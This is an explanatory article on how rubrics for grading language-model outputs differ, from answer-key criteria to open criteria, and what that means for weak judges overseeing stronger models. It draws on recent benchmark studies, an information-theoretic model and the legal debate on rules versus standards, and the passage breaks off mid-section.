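# Rubrics that contain the answer and rubrics that leave the judgment to the judge

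## What separates an answer-key rubric from open criteria?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where they help different markers grade the same work consistently, and AI developers now use them to grade the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria. Each criterion should be written in plain language, relate clearly to the others without overlapping them, and allow a check that another grader could repeat.

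The rubric author, a person or a model, writes the criteria. The graded model answers a question, and the judge, usually also a language model, judges the response on each criterion. People who oversee a strong model depend on these verdicts. If the judge is weaker than the graded model and could not reliably do the task itself, it has no independent way to tell a correct solution from a fluent mistake. A rubric can supply some of the missing knowledge, and how much depends on what its author put into the criteria.

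### A scale from stated answer to named quality

An *answer-key criterion*, such as "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", states the expected content, so the judge only checks whether the response contains it. A *partly specified criterion*, such as "names the capital of Canada", specifies what to look for without giving the answer. An *open criterion*, such as "the geographical facts are correct", names a quality like accuracy, sound reasoning or completeness and leaves the judge to decide whether the response has it.

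One way to place a criterion on this scale is to ask whether a reader who cannot answer the question could still apply it. Someone who knows nothing about Canada can apply the Ottawa criterion by looking for the claim in the response. With "names the capital of Canada", the same reader can confirm that the response gives some city as the capital, but would also pass a response that says Toronto. The reader can only guess whether a response meets the criterion "the geographical facts are correct".

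Partly specified criteria, in the middle of the scale, deserve the most suspicion because they look easy to check. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, tells its rubric author that a criterion may require particular names, numbers, dates or citations only if the correct ones are stated in the question, follow from it by ordinary reasoning, or are common knowledge. Otherwise, a judge that checks only whether such details are present will reward invented ones and penalize a response that says the information is missing.

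Some criteria pass the test without containing any answer. A judge can apply "Uses a bullet-point list" without knowing the subject. The scale applies only to criteria about content, and for these the test concerns only whether the judge needs to know the subject. The judge must still read well enough to recognise the expected content when it is worded differently.

### One exam question under two rubrics

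*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard test for models) built from the written entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, with 919 subquestions from 2022 to 2025. The universities publish expected answers but no rubrics that a program could use, so Santos and colleagues gave each question and its official answer to Sabiá-4, a Portuguese-language model, and had it break the answer into criteria that a response either meets or fails. Sabiá-4 also served as the judge. Each criterion counts equally, so a response that meets *m* of *k* criteria scores 10 × *m*/*k*.

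Their illustration is the instruction "Explain the role of ATP in muscle contraction", ATP being the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The expected answer, in translation, is that ATP provides energy for the detachment of the cross-bridges between actin and myosin. Actin and myosin are the two proteins that slide past each other when a muscle shortens, and the cross-bridges are the points where the heads of the myosin molecules grip the actin. Three criteria come out of this answer:

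1. ATP provides energy for the process.
2. The response mentions the detachment of the cross-bridges.
3. The response names actin and myosin.

All three are answer-key criteria. A judge that has never met the word "myosin" can apply them.

An open version of the same rubric might read:

1. The response explains a mechanism by which ATP contributes to contraction.
2. Its physiological claims are correct.
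3. The explanation is complete enough for an exam answer at this level.

Suppose a correct response differs from what the author expected. It says that myosin splits ATP and uses the energy to return its head to the cocked position, from which it can pull on actin again. It also says that ATP powers the pump that returns calcium to its store inside the muscle fibre, so the fibre can relax and contract again. Both claims are standard textbook physiology, but neither mentions detachment.

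Two other responses make useful company for it. One is the example that Santos and colleagues score themselves: it describes ATP as an energy source and names the two proteins but gives no detachment mechanism (suppose it gives no mechanism at all). The other is false. It claims that ATP pumps calcium *out* of the store to start the contraction, and that the calcium then draws actin and myosin together. In fact calcium flows out through open channels without any pumping, and myosin does the pulling. Worked through by hand, the scores are these:

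| Response | Answer-key rubric | Open rubric, judge who knows the physiology |
|---|---|---|
| Energy source and both proteins, no mechanism | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Re-cocking of the myosin head and the calcium pump | 6.67 | 6.67 or 10 |
| False account of the calcium pump | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The three responses tie under the answer-key rubric. Each meets the first and third criteria but fails the second, which is the only one about mechanism and accepts just one mechanism. The rubric's strengths are that any judge who applies it will give 10 to a response that reproduces the expected answer, and will withhold full marks from the false response without needing to know why it is false.

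A judge using the open rubric can tell which of the two departing responses is correct only if they know which way the calcium pump works. Otherwise, both responses are confident accounts of calcium and ATP, and the judge has no grounds for preferring either. Even an informed judge must decide how complete the answer has to be. A strict examiner could object that the calcium pump belongs to relaxation rather than contraction, or that any account of ATP's role should include detachment, which is why the middle row has two possible scores. The same examiner might also fault the official answer, since textbooks attribute detachment to the *binding* of ATP and re-cocking to the energy released when ATP is split.

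Small changes move the answer-key score a lot. If the departing response wrote "thin filament", the structure that actin forms, instead of "actin", a literal judge would mark the third criterion as unmet too, and the score would drop to 3.33. Weights can widen the gap. Tkachenko and colleagues label criteria critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1, and calculate the score by dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. A rubric writer who marked detachment as critical and the other two criteria as minor would give the departing response 2/7 of the marks, under 3 out of 10.

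Santos and colleagues checked their judge, Sabiá-4, against two human reviewers on responses from five models to 11 subquestions. Sabiá-4 agreed with the reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of criteria, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Its most common error was to pass a criterion that the humans failed. The reviewers used the same criteria as the model, so the agreement is evidence of how well Sabiá-4 matches responses to criteria, but not of whether a criterion such as the second one should have stood alone. By the benchmark's own scores, Sabiá-4 also graded a stronger model, which is the imbalance that matters for oversight. It scored 8.60 as a candidate, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 9.10.

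### Specific to the question, or containing its answer

An *instance-specific rubric* addresses one question, and a *general rubric* serves for many. People often confuse this distinction with whether a rubric contains the answer, and Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) come close to equating the two in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They contrast two criteria for a medical chatbot: "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg" and "include all relevant clinical facts". They argue that the general criterion requires the judge to know all clinical facts, while the specific one spells out exactly what to do.

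The dosage criterion, however, does not state a dose. A judge that does not know how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) a 50 kg person may take can confirm only that the response gives guidance for that weight, and would pass a dangerous figure as well as a safe one. By the test above, this criterion is partly specified, and an answer-key version would state the number of milligrams. The contrast that Skalnes and colleagues draw still holds, but in a weaker form. Their specific criterion narrows the knowledge the judge needs from all of medicine to one fact, but the judge must still supply that fact.

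A rubric can be specific throughout without containing the answer. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of machine-written rubrics, includes one for a user who asks whether direct air carbon capture (machines that remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere) is a significant financial venture and wants a quotation from a recent source, with its date. The response must state explicitly whether the technology is such a venture, include a direct quotation, mention the publication date and discuss the economic implications. These requirements are specific to that request, but the judge can't learn from them whether the technology is a good investment or whether the quoted report exists.

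The opposite combination, a general rubric that contains the answers, is very rare because one list cannot state the answer to every question it is used for. General prohibitions come closest. Tkachenko and colleagues give the example that a response should not recommend taking prescription medicines unsupervised. A judge could apply this rule to many medical questions without being able to answer them.

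The two taxonomies in the survey by Chen and colleagues also do not distinguish criteria that state the answer from criteria that do not. They sort rubrics by whether the criteria concern the final output or the reasoning steps, by how finely the criteria divide the judgment, and by whether they are based on the task, observed behaviour or outside knowledge. "The reasoning is valid, yes or no" is as fine-grained in form as "states that the answer is 12", but the judge has to work out far more to apply it.

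If question-specific rubrics outperform general ones in an experiment, the gain may come from the answers in the criteria or from the directions about where to look. Researchers can separate these two effects only by changing one while holding the other fixed.

### How the answer gets into the rubric

The most direct way to produce an answer-key rubric is to have the rubric author split a reference answer into separate claims and turn each claim into a criterion, as in the Brazilian exam. Examiners of mathematical proofs do something similar when they write a marking scheme that gives points for each step of a worked solution. Developers who use rubrics as training rewards can also give the rubric author a reference answer.

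Both people and models write rubrics that contain the answer. For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had subject experts write 820 original problems, 528 of which have their own rubrics, with a median of six criteria. Each rubric had to cover the ideal response so fully that a reader could reconstruct the answer from the rubric alone. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, but the United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Four frontier models averaged 0.48 out of 1 on this problem, and Patel and colleagues report that models mostly take the letter at face value. The first criterion requires the response to note that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955, which even a judge that would have missed the forgery can easily check.

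The answer also enters through the instructions that rubric writers follow. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a guide that requires every criterion to be self-contained. The guide marks "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as bad and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as good. It also bars criteria that need an outside search, so "names any of the Nobel Prize winners in Physics in 2023" is bad and a version that lists Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier is good. Both pairs had appeared in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), an earlier paper on rubrics as training rewards. Patel and colleagues have the same rule with a geometry example, in which "Calculates the length of side AB" becomes "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". Tkachenko and colleagues take the rule furthest, with a guide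 that replaces a criterion about "any of the actors" in *The Princess Bride* with one that lists eighteen names.

The reasons for putting the answer in the criterion are practical. In the Rubricon set-up, the judge sees only the response and one criterion at a time, without the question, so the criterion must contain whatever else the judge needs. Tkachenko and colleagues want criteria that a grader can apply quickly, without internet access and "without specialized knowledge". They object to a criterion that mentions only "the male lead actor" in the film *Dune* because the grader would have to look him up. Patel and colleagues want criteria that a judge can apply without seeing the reference answer, and they rewrote those on which several judge models reported low confidence. Shen and colleagues instruct their judge to set aside its own opinions and any external knowledge, so it could not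 properly apply "mentions the capital city of Canada" even if it knew the capital.

These are mainly arguments for cheap and repeatable grading. Tkachenko and colleagues come close to addressing oversight, though, because they want rubrics that stay useful for stronger future models and exclude criteria that a simple judge cannot grade reliably.

The rule is safest where a question has one answer. Patel and colleagues require each problem to have "a single, verifiable truth", and reviewers look for alternative valid interpretations before a problem enters the benchmark. The other guides serve open-ended tasks, where the author may know only one of several good answers. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore tell the author to skip or downgrade a criterion if a response could reach a correct answer by another valid route and still fail it. In the muscle question, that check would catch the detachment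 criterion, provided the author thought of re-cocking while checking.

The author faces a harder problem without a reference answer. Skalnes and colleagues generate their rubrics from the user's question alone. Shen and colleagues supply the question and, in their main method, eight sample responses from other models, any of which may be wrong. The facts in a self-contained criterion must then come from the author's own knowledge or from the samples, and a mistaken author gives the judge an error to match responses against. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a writing guide that tells the author to include specific facts, dates or formulas only when highly certain of them, and otherwise not to invent them. An unsure author who follows that advice will write criteria closer to the open end of the scale.

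The prompt Shen and colleagues use contains both the Ottawa rule and an instruction that a new criterion must not answer the question directly. If a user asks for the capital of Canada, no criterion about the capital can satisfy both. Perhaps they intend the criterion's author to state supporting facts and withhold the final answer, but the prompt includes no guidance on reconciling the two instructions.

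### Guides that keep the answer out

Liu and colleagues ask for nearly the reverse. They have a language model write the rubric. The model first lists the explicit requirements in the user's request, such as length or format, as "hard rules". It then compares better and worse responses and notes what makes the better ones better. These notes may be specific, for instance that the preferred response correctly described Zeus as a myth. The prompt's last step, "mandatory abstraction", requires the model to turn every such note into a principle that would hold in any domain. An item that still names concrete facts, people, events or topics is invalid.

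Their stated reason is that the rubric should work for any response to the request, including those unlike the examples the author saw. Under this procedure, the muscle question's note "the better response mentions the detachment of the cross-bridges" would become something like "the response explains the underlying mechanism accurately". The response about re-cocking could then earn full credit, but so could the false one if the judge did not know the physiology.

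The judge's instructions then have to supply what the criteria leave out. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also uses criteria labelled as principles, and its judge must normally keep the score below 40 when a central claim is materially incorrect, however long or confident the response. The instruction doesn't specify which claims are incorrect. A worked example in the grader prompt of *RubricHub* (2026) applies the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" to a response that calls smoking bad for you, and the judge rules correctly because practically every model can identify smoking as harmful. Shen and colleagues give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a criterion too vague to use.

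Even researchers who insist that criteria state the answer write open criteria when a task needs them. One problem from Patel and colleagues is to explain a difficulty in polymer chemistry to a friend who became a coal miner, and its first criterion is that the response avoids "scientific basics or unnecessary detail". Their guide requires criteria to be specific and quick to verify, but it is hard to see what answer the experts could have written into this one. The judge has to decide how much detail is unnecessary, because that depends on the paragraph and the reader.

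## How much of the author's knowledge does each form pass on?

An expert who writes an answer-key criterion gives the judge the answer. With a partly specified criterion, the expert tells the judge which claim in the response matters, but the judge must still supply the answer. With an open criterion, the expert tells the judge at most what to pay attention to.

### The transfer in bits

Information theory can measure this knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a question has four options that seem equally likely to the judge. Choosing the right one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The criterion "the answer is C" supplies both bits, while "the answer is accurate" supplies none, because the judge still has reason to give each option a 25% chance after reading it. A hint can supply part of the information. If two of the four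 options are even numbers, "the answer is even" supplies 1 bit.

Many partly specified criteria are useful because they direct the judge's attention, though they contain no information about the answer. If a response makes eight claims and any of them could equally be the one that decides the grade, a criterion that identifies that claim gives the judge 3 bits of information about where to look, but none about whether the claim is true.

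The amount of information a key passes on depends on what the judge already knows and how often the author is right. A judge that rightly puts 90% on one option and spreads the rest evenly has only about 0.63 bits left to learn, and a judge that already knows the answer gains nothing from the key. If the author picks the right option nine times in ten, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three, the key carries about 1.37 bits. At seven times in ten it carries 0.64, less than a third of the full 2 bits. A judge instructed to match responses against the key will treat even an unreliable key as certain.

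Questions with several right answers cause a different problem. Suppose two of the four options are acceptable, and the judge knows that there are two but not which. Six pairs are possible. A key that names one acceptable option narrows these to three, which gives the judge 1 bit of information, but the judge still can't tell which of the remaining options is also acceptable. A judge that fails every response that doesn't match the key always fails the other right answer. With free-text questions, the author may not know how many right answers exist.

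### Knowing the answer and knowing how to check it

An open criterion can leave out the answer and still pass on some of what an expert knows about where people go wrong and how to test a claim. "The proof is valid" passes on very little of this knowledge. "Each step follows from earlier ones, and no step divides by a quantity that could be zero" passes on more, because it names an error that is easy to miss. It is still an open criterion, since the judge must decide whether the steps follow. In the muscle question, the author could ask the judge to check which way the calcium moves without saying which way is right. This would help a judge that knows the physiology but might have overlooked the point, though not one that doesn't know the physiology.

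Knowledge of method is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Factoring 8051 by hand is tedious. The criterion "gives two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051" does not state that the factors are 83 and 97, but any judge that can multiply can apply it. It works however the factors were found, and an author could write it even after factoring the number incorrectly. The criterion is only partly specified, but it avoids the usual problem with such criteria because the judge has the skill needed to check the answer.

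The bit counts above leave out this kind of help because they take the judge's probabilities as given. The factors of 8051 follow from the number itself, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing about them from any rubric. But a real judge has limited ability, so a good procedure can help it as much as a fact. Such procedures are common in mathematics and programming and much rarer elsewhere. Checking a diagnosis or a date usually requires further facts, which the judge may also lack.

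### Authors who lack the expert's knowledge

Unlike the rubric writers discussed so far, a model that writes a rubric from the question alone may not know the subject, and it can pass on only what it knows. Skalnes and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of an expert's rubric a model's rubric captures. They drew 105 queries from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with expert-written rubrics, and had three models write their own rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each query, then edited its answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in the generated rubric. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded both versions on the expert rubric.

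The measure is the net gain in expert criteria met after the edit, divided by the number that the original answers failed. If the original answers failed ten expert criteria, and the edited answers met three of those but failed one that the originals had met, the score would be 0.2. A generated rubric that contained what the experts knew would score close to 1.

Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with openly available weights, produced no improvement on the expert rubrics, while those by Opus-5, a frontier model, produced a small but statistically significant one. Older methods of comparison had not shown this. On four published measures, based on overlap in meaning between criteria or on how the two rubrics score and rank responses, rubrics by all three authors scored a respectable-looking 0.3 to 0.75.

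But when the model edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers' scores on the expert rubrics did fall substantially. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that the generated rubrics are mainly useful for detecting that answers have got worse. Part of the asymmetry may come from the edits, since making an answer fail every criterion can damage the whole answer, while making it meet them adds little beyond the listed items. The experiment also does not separate criteria that state content from criteria that only name a topic, so the generated rubrics may have lacked the experts' answers, their sense of what mattered, or both.

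### A model of the trade-off

A small model helps show when passing on the answer is worth the risk of rejecting other answers. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Begin with correct responses only. A share *a* of them depart from the key in content, method or form. A judge with the key accepts 95% of the responses that match, losing a few to unusual wording, and 20% of those that depart. Of all correct responses it therefore accepts

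0.95(1 − *a*) + 0.20*a* = 0.95 − 0.75*a*.

A judge with open criteria accepts a share *s* of correct responses, whatever their route. The two forms lead to equal acceptance when *a*, the share of correct responses that depart from the key, is (0.95 − *s*)/0.75. That is 40% for a weak judge with *s* = 0.65 and about 7% for a strong judge with *s* = 0.90. If a fifth of correct responses depart from the key, a judge using it accepts 80% of all correct responses, which is more than the weak judge accepts with open criteria but less than the strong judge does.

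A judge must also reject wrong responses. Suppose half of all responses are wrong. Suppose also that with open criteria the weak judge accepts 40% of the wrong responses and the strong judge 10%, while with the key each accepts 5%. If we score each form by the share of its verdicts that are correct, the points at which the two forms tie move far in the key's favour, to 87% and 13%.

The 5% figure is too favorable to the key, though. In the muscle question, the false account of the calcium pump earned the same marks as the correct response that departed from the key, because it contained the expected words. If the judge with the key accepts 25% of wrong responses, the point at which the two forms tie for the weak judge falls back to 60%, and the strong judge does better with open criteria even if no correct response departs from the key.

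A wrong key is worse still. No correct response matches it, so the judge accepts only 20% of them. If the key is wrong with probability *w*, the effect on correct responses is the same as raising the departing share from *a* to *a* + *w* − *aw*. Here is where the ties fall in each case, including a key that is wrong one time in ten:

| Assumptions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 40% | 7% |
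| Half of responses wrong, 5% of those accepted with the key | 87% | 13% |
| Half of responses wrong, 25% of those accepted with the key | 60% | Open criteria better at any share |
| Correct responses only, key wrong one time in ten | 33% | Open criteria better at any share |

The last row still understates the harm because it leaves out wrong responses that repeat the author's mistake. If similar models wrote the key and the response, 40% of wrong responses could plausibly repeat it. When the key is wrong, the judge would then accept 95% of those responses and 5% of the other wrong ones, or 41% of wrong responses overall. It would be about twice as likely to accept a wrong response as a correct one.

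The model leaves out a good deal. It has a single verdict where real rubrics have weighted lists, and it counts the two kinds of error equally. Someone overseeing a strong model may care far more about accepting wrong work than about rejecting correct work. If accepting wrong work counts three times as much, the weak judge in the second row should always have the key, and the point at which the two forms tie for the strong judge rises to 27%.

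The 20% probably also varies between judges. A strong judge that is allowed to recognise equivalent answers might accept 60% of departing responses even when it has the key, which would double its first tie to 14%. A weak judge with open criteria probably does worse on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones, but the model uses the same *s* for both.

In practice, *a* is the hardest number to get. The author can't estimate it from the responses they had in mind, because departing responses are the ones they did not anticipate. Someone who knows the subject would have to grade a sample of responses without the key and count how many correct ones the key would have excluded.

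### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long discussed a similar choice between rules and standards. A legislature can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or require drivers to travel at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. Under the rule, lawmakers decide the limit before anyone drives, whereas the standard leaves a court to decide afterward what speed was reasonable.

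Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out their content in advance, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later examines what they did.

Rules are therefore more worthwhile the more often they are used. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stating the answer in a rubric takes an expert two extra hours and saves a capable judge three minutes on every response. After 40 responses, the judge has saved as much time as the expert spent. A benchmark that developers run on every new model will pass that number, as will a training run that samples many responses to each question, but a question that comes up once probably won't. When the judge is a cheap model, its time hardly matters, and the choice between the two forms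 depends mostly on errors.

Rules also produce errors. The speed limit is over-inclusive because it catches a driver doing 60 on an empty motorway in good weather, and under-inclusive because it permits 55 in thick fog. An answer key has both faults, because the judge rejects a correct response that departs from it and accepts a wrong one that contains the expected content. Kaplow weighs these errors against the drawbacks of standards, where the errors come from whoever decides the case.

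In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) also distinguishes how finely a law divides up behaviour from when lawmakers or courts supply that detail. A law can be intricate and still leave its content to the court. Similarly, the carbon capture rubric was intricate but left its content to the judge.

### Why some discretion always remains

However complete an author makes an answer key, the judge still has something to decide. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that lawmakers can't write rules that leave judges nothing to decide. He says that law must refer to classes of people, acts and things, and that it works only because of "a widely diffused capacity to recognize" particular cases as members of those classes. The judge of an answer-key criterion needs this capacity too, for instance to decide whether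 "thin filament" counts as naming actin. The author could add a list of synonyms, but the judge would have to interpret those as well.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the two handicaps that Hart thought lawmakers could not escape, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park. Its drafters were thinking of cars and did not foresee a child's electric toy car, so they never decided whether children's play mattered more than quiet. When a child brings one to the park, a court must weigh the two. Rubric authors have both handicaps. Whoever wrote the detachment criterion for the muscle question may not have thought of re-cocking, and may not have decided how complete a passing answer had to be.

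Hart set out his view of discretion in an essay he wrote at Harvard in 1956, which was published only decades later as *Discretion* (2013). Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes the position as a middle ground between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, in which the decision-maker reasons under constraints. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart also valued the looseness of rules because it allows people to interpret a rule sensibly in situations its authors did not foresee. That is also the best argument for open criteria, provided the judge can interpret them sensibly.

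Ronald Dworkin attacked Hart's account of judicial discretion, a dispute Shiner revisits. Dworkin held that principles still bind a judge when the rules run out, so a hard case has a right answer for the judge to find. A rubric judge even more clearly has a right answer to find on factual questions, because the direction in which calcium flows does not depend on the verdict. Hart's account fits better where the author has no settled view for the judge to discover, such as on how much chemistry is too much for a friend who mines coal.

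### Where the comparison with law breaks down

Caputo argues that AI models already act like judges, because they interpret language and choose what to do in situations nobody described in advance. He means models in general, but a model that applies written criteria to a response is closer to a court than most. Three differences between such a model and a court still matter when choosing between the two forms of rubric.

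The largest limit is the judge's competence. In Kaplow's analysis, a standard takes more effort to apply than a rule, which implies that an adjudicator can apply it with enough effort. A weak judge may be unable to apply an open criterion however long it works. Hart's defence of discretion has the same limit because it depends on reasoned decisions, and a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can write fluent reasons for a wrong verdict.

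Law and grading also differ in whether a rule should be public. One of Kaplow's arguments for rules is that people can easily find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it, which is what a legislature wants. But an answer key has to stay hidden from the model while it answers, because otherwise the test would show only that the model can copy. An open criterion reveals much less, so a developer can often show it to the model without spoiling the test.

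Finally, courts build on their own decisions. In Caputo's simplified starting picture, a judge gives reasons, later judges treat the case as precedent, and the meaning of a vague rule becomes clearer as cases accumulate. A rubric judge usually grades each response afresh, so a criterion such as "the explanation is complete" doesn't become clearer with use. A developer could imitate precedent by attaching graded examples to an open criterion. The examples would pass on some of the author's knowledge if someone who knew the subject had graded them. If the weak judge graded them itself, its early mistakes would influence its later verdicts.

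## What happens when the answer is removed from the rubric or replaced with a wrong one?

The most direct way to measure how much a stated answer helps a judge is to delete it from the rubric and have the same judge grade the same responses again. Lin (2026) did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Other researchers replaced the answer with a wrong one, which tests whether judges follow the answer key at all.

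### Deleting the official answer

Lin built a tool that turns published exams into benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, reads each exam paper once and extracts the questions, the official answers and any marking criteria the examining board has published. Cheaper models then do all the grading. The design assumes that a judge with this material needs very little ability of its own.

To test the assumption, Lin chose 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects, from mathematics to civics, each worth between 1 and 25 points. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it replies. Each of these six configurations then graded all six sets of answers three times. Lin also had them grade a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers to check both ends of the scale. The blank sheet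 scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly affected the marks. More effort raised Luna's scores as a candidate from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the marks it gave as a judge by only about 0.001. Sonnet's scores as a candidate did not change with effort. Six frontier configurations (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, at three settings each) also graded everything once, and their marks were about as close to the cheap judges' consensus as the cheap judges' own marks were.

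Lin measures agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), a statistic from educational testing. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from differences between the judges:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + leftover variance).

In Lin's main experiment, differences between answers made up 95.6% of the variance and differences between judges 0.2%. The rest arose when a judge scored one particular answer unusually high or low. At an ICC of 1, any judge could replace any other, while at 0 a score depends entirely on which judge gave it. Paying for more capable judges did not increase agreement. The two most expensive judges had an ICC of 0.813 and the two cheapest 0.913.

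An ICC can fall because judges disagree more, or because they give every answer nearly the same mark. Suppose judges' marks for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.08. If marks differ between answers with a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.0484/(0.0484 + 0.0064), or about 0.88. If the standard deviation between answers is only 0.05, the ICC drops to 0.28, though the judges disagree no more than before. Lin found this pattern in six questions for which the boards had published at most a reference answer. The ICC for those questions was 0.466, against 0.94 or more elsewhere, because every answer got a similar mark. But those questions were mostly free writing, so either the missing criteria or the type of question could have caused the similar marks.

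An ablation, which removes a component to see what it contributed, avoids this problem because the questions and responses stay the same. Lin took the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics and first removed the criteria and the levels of credit, leaving the official answer. The ICC went from 0.880 to 0.888, and scores rose by only 0.016 of full marks. Lin then removed the official answer too, so the judges saw only the question and the response. The ICC fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Even the score for the sheet of official answers fell to 0.957, since the judges no longer had anything to match it against.

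Reasoning effort also mattered more without the answer. Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, a gap twice as large as when the judges had the answer.

Under the full rubric, five of the twelve questions clearly separated the six candidates. With the official answer removed, a mathematics question and a civics question still separated them as well as before. Lin's explanation is that a judge can work out these answers itself and grade against them. On questions that a judge can check only against the official answer, the spread between candidates shrank to 30–36% of its former size.

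Lin concludes that nearly all of a rubric's effect comes from the official answer. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that criteria add little once the judge has that answer, because judges never used the criteria without it on questions that had one. Criteria that restate the official answer step by step might have worked just as well alone, while criteria that only name qualities might have barely helped.

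The comparison between answer and criteria also rests on nine questions at most, because three of the twelve were essays with no official answer. Scores on the essays never distinguished the candidates, whether the judges had a 26-level scale or nothing. No human marked the responses, so the judges could agree with each other and still be wrong. The judges were cheap only compared with frontier models. The same configurations averaged at least 79% of full marks as candidates, so they were much more capable than a judge that could not do the task.

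### Smaller judges

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly removed the reference answer, but tested much smaller judges and compared their verdicts with human labels. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled every response. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the judges; the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

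| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.80 | 80.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80 | 78.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00 | 74.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10 | 62.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95 | 55.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.15 | 44.50 |

Qwen3-4B with the answer easily beat a model almost sixty times its size that didn't have it, and even Qwen3-1.7B with the answer matched that larger model. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee a strong model with a weak judge. But Llama-3.2-3B gained under six points from the answer, and Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing and did worse than guessing. Even with the answer, a judge has to compare two pieces of text, which these two models could barely do.

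Judges can make mistakes when comparing a response with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues found that they often reject a response that lists several values in a different order from the reference, or that leaves an algebraic expression unsimplified. They also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. Qwen3-32B, again given the reference answer, judged 71.8% of these correctly. Both sets leave out proofs and open-ended questions, so the benchmark covers tasks where a reference answer should work best.

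### Specific, general and absent criteria

Apart from Lin's three essays, which never separated the candidates, neither deletion experiment had judges grade by criteria alone. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared rubrics at different levels of detail. The material comes from HealthBench, the set of health queries with physicians' rubrics. Judges from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad response to each query under four conditions:

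- no rubric, so that the judge gave a single overall score;
- five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- criteria from a pool of 37, each of which applies to many queries;
- the criteria that physicians wrote for that query.

The judges preferred the good response most reliably when they used the physicians' query-specific criteria. The shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. With the coarser rubrics, judges often decided that both responses met the same criteria, which produced ties. One would expect a weak judge to do this with open criteria.

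The comparison probably overstates how well the specific rubrics work. Physicians wrote the good responses. To produce the bad ones, Dhole gave a model the query and rubrics for other, randomly chosen queries, and instructed it to satisfy those rubrics. A response written that way is likely to miss the point of the query, which makes it easy to catch with criteria about that query. A response on the right topic with the wrong facts would be a harder test, and a more relevant one for oversight.

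The physicians' criteria also tend to contain the answer. In one query, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric lists the complications the response should mention, including breech position, cord prolapse and heavy bleeding. The judges may have benefited from this content or from criteria that fitted the query, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

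### Judges that override a wrong key

A correct answer helps judges so much that a wrong one could do a lot of damage if they follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on thirteen judges with questions from four question-answering datasets. For each question, they replaced the reference answer with a wrong one and wrote two responses, one that gave the true answer and one that repeated the wrong reference. The judges were instructed to grade against the reference, so a judge that complied would fail the true response and pass the false one.

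Some replacements were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, and others were plausible wrong answers suggested by GPT-5. The researchers kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' own beliefs. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the random reference is "Bing Russell" instead of Shere Khan. A judge that wrote out its reasoning identified the reference as wrong and failed the response that matched it.

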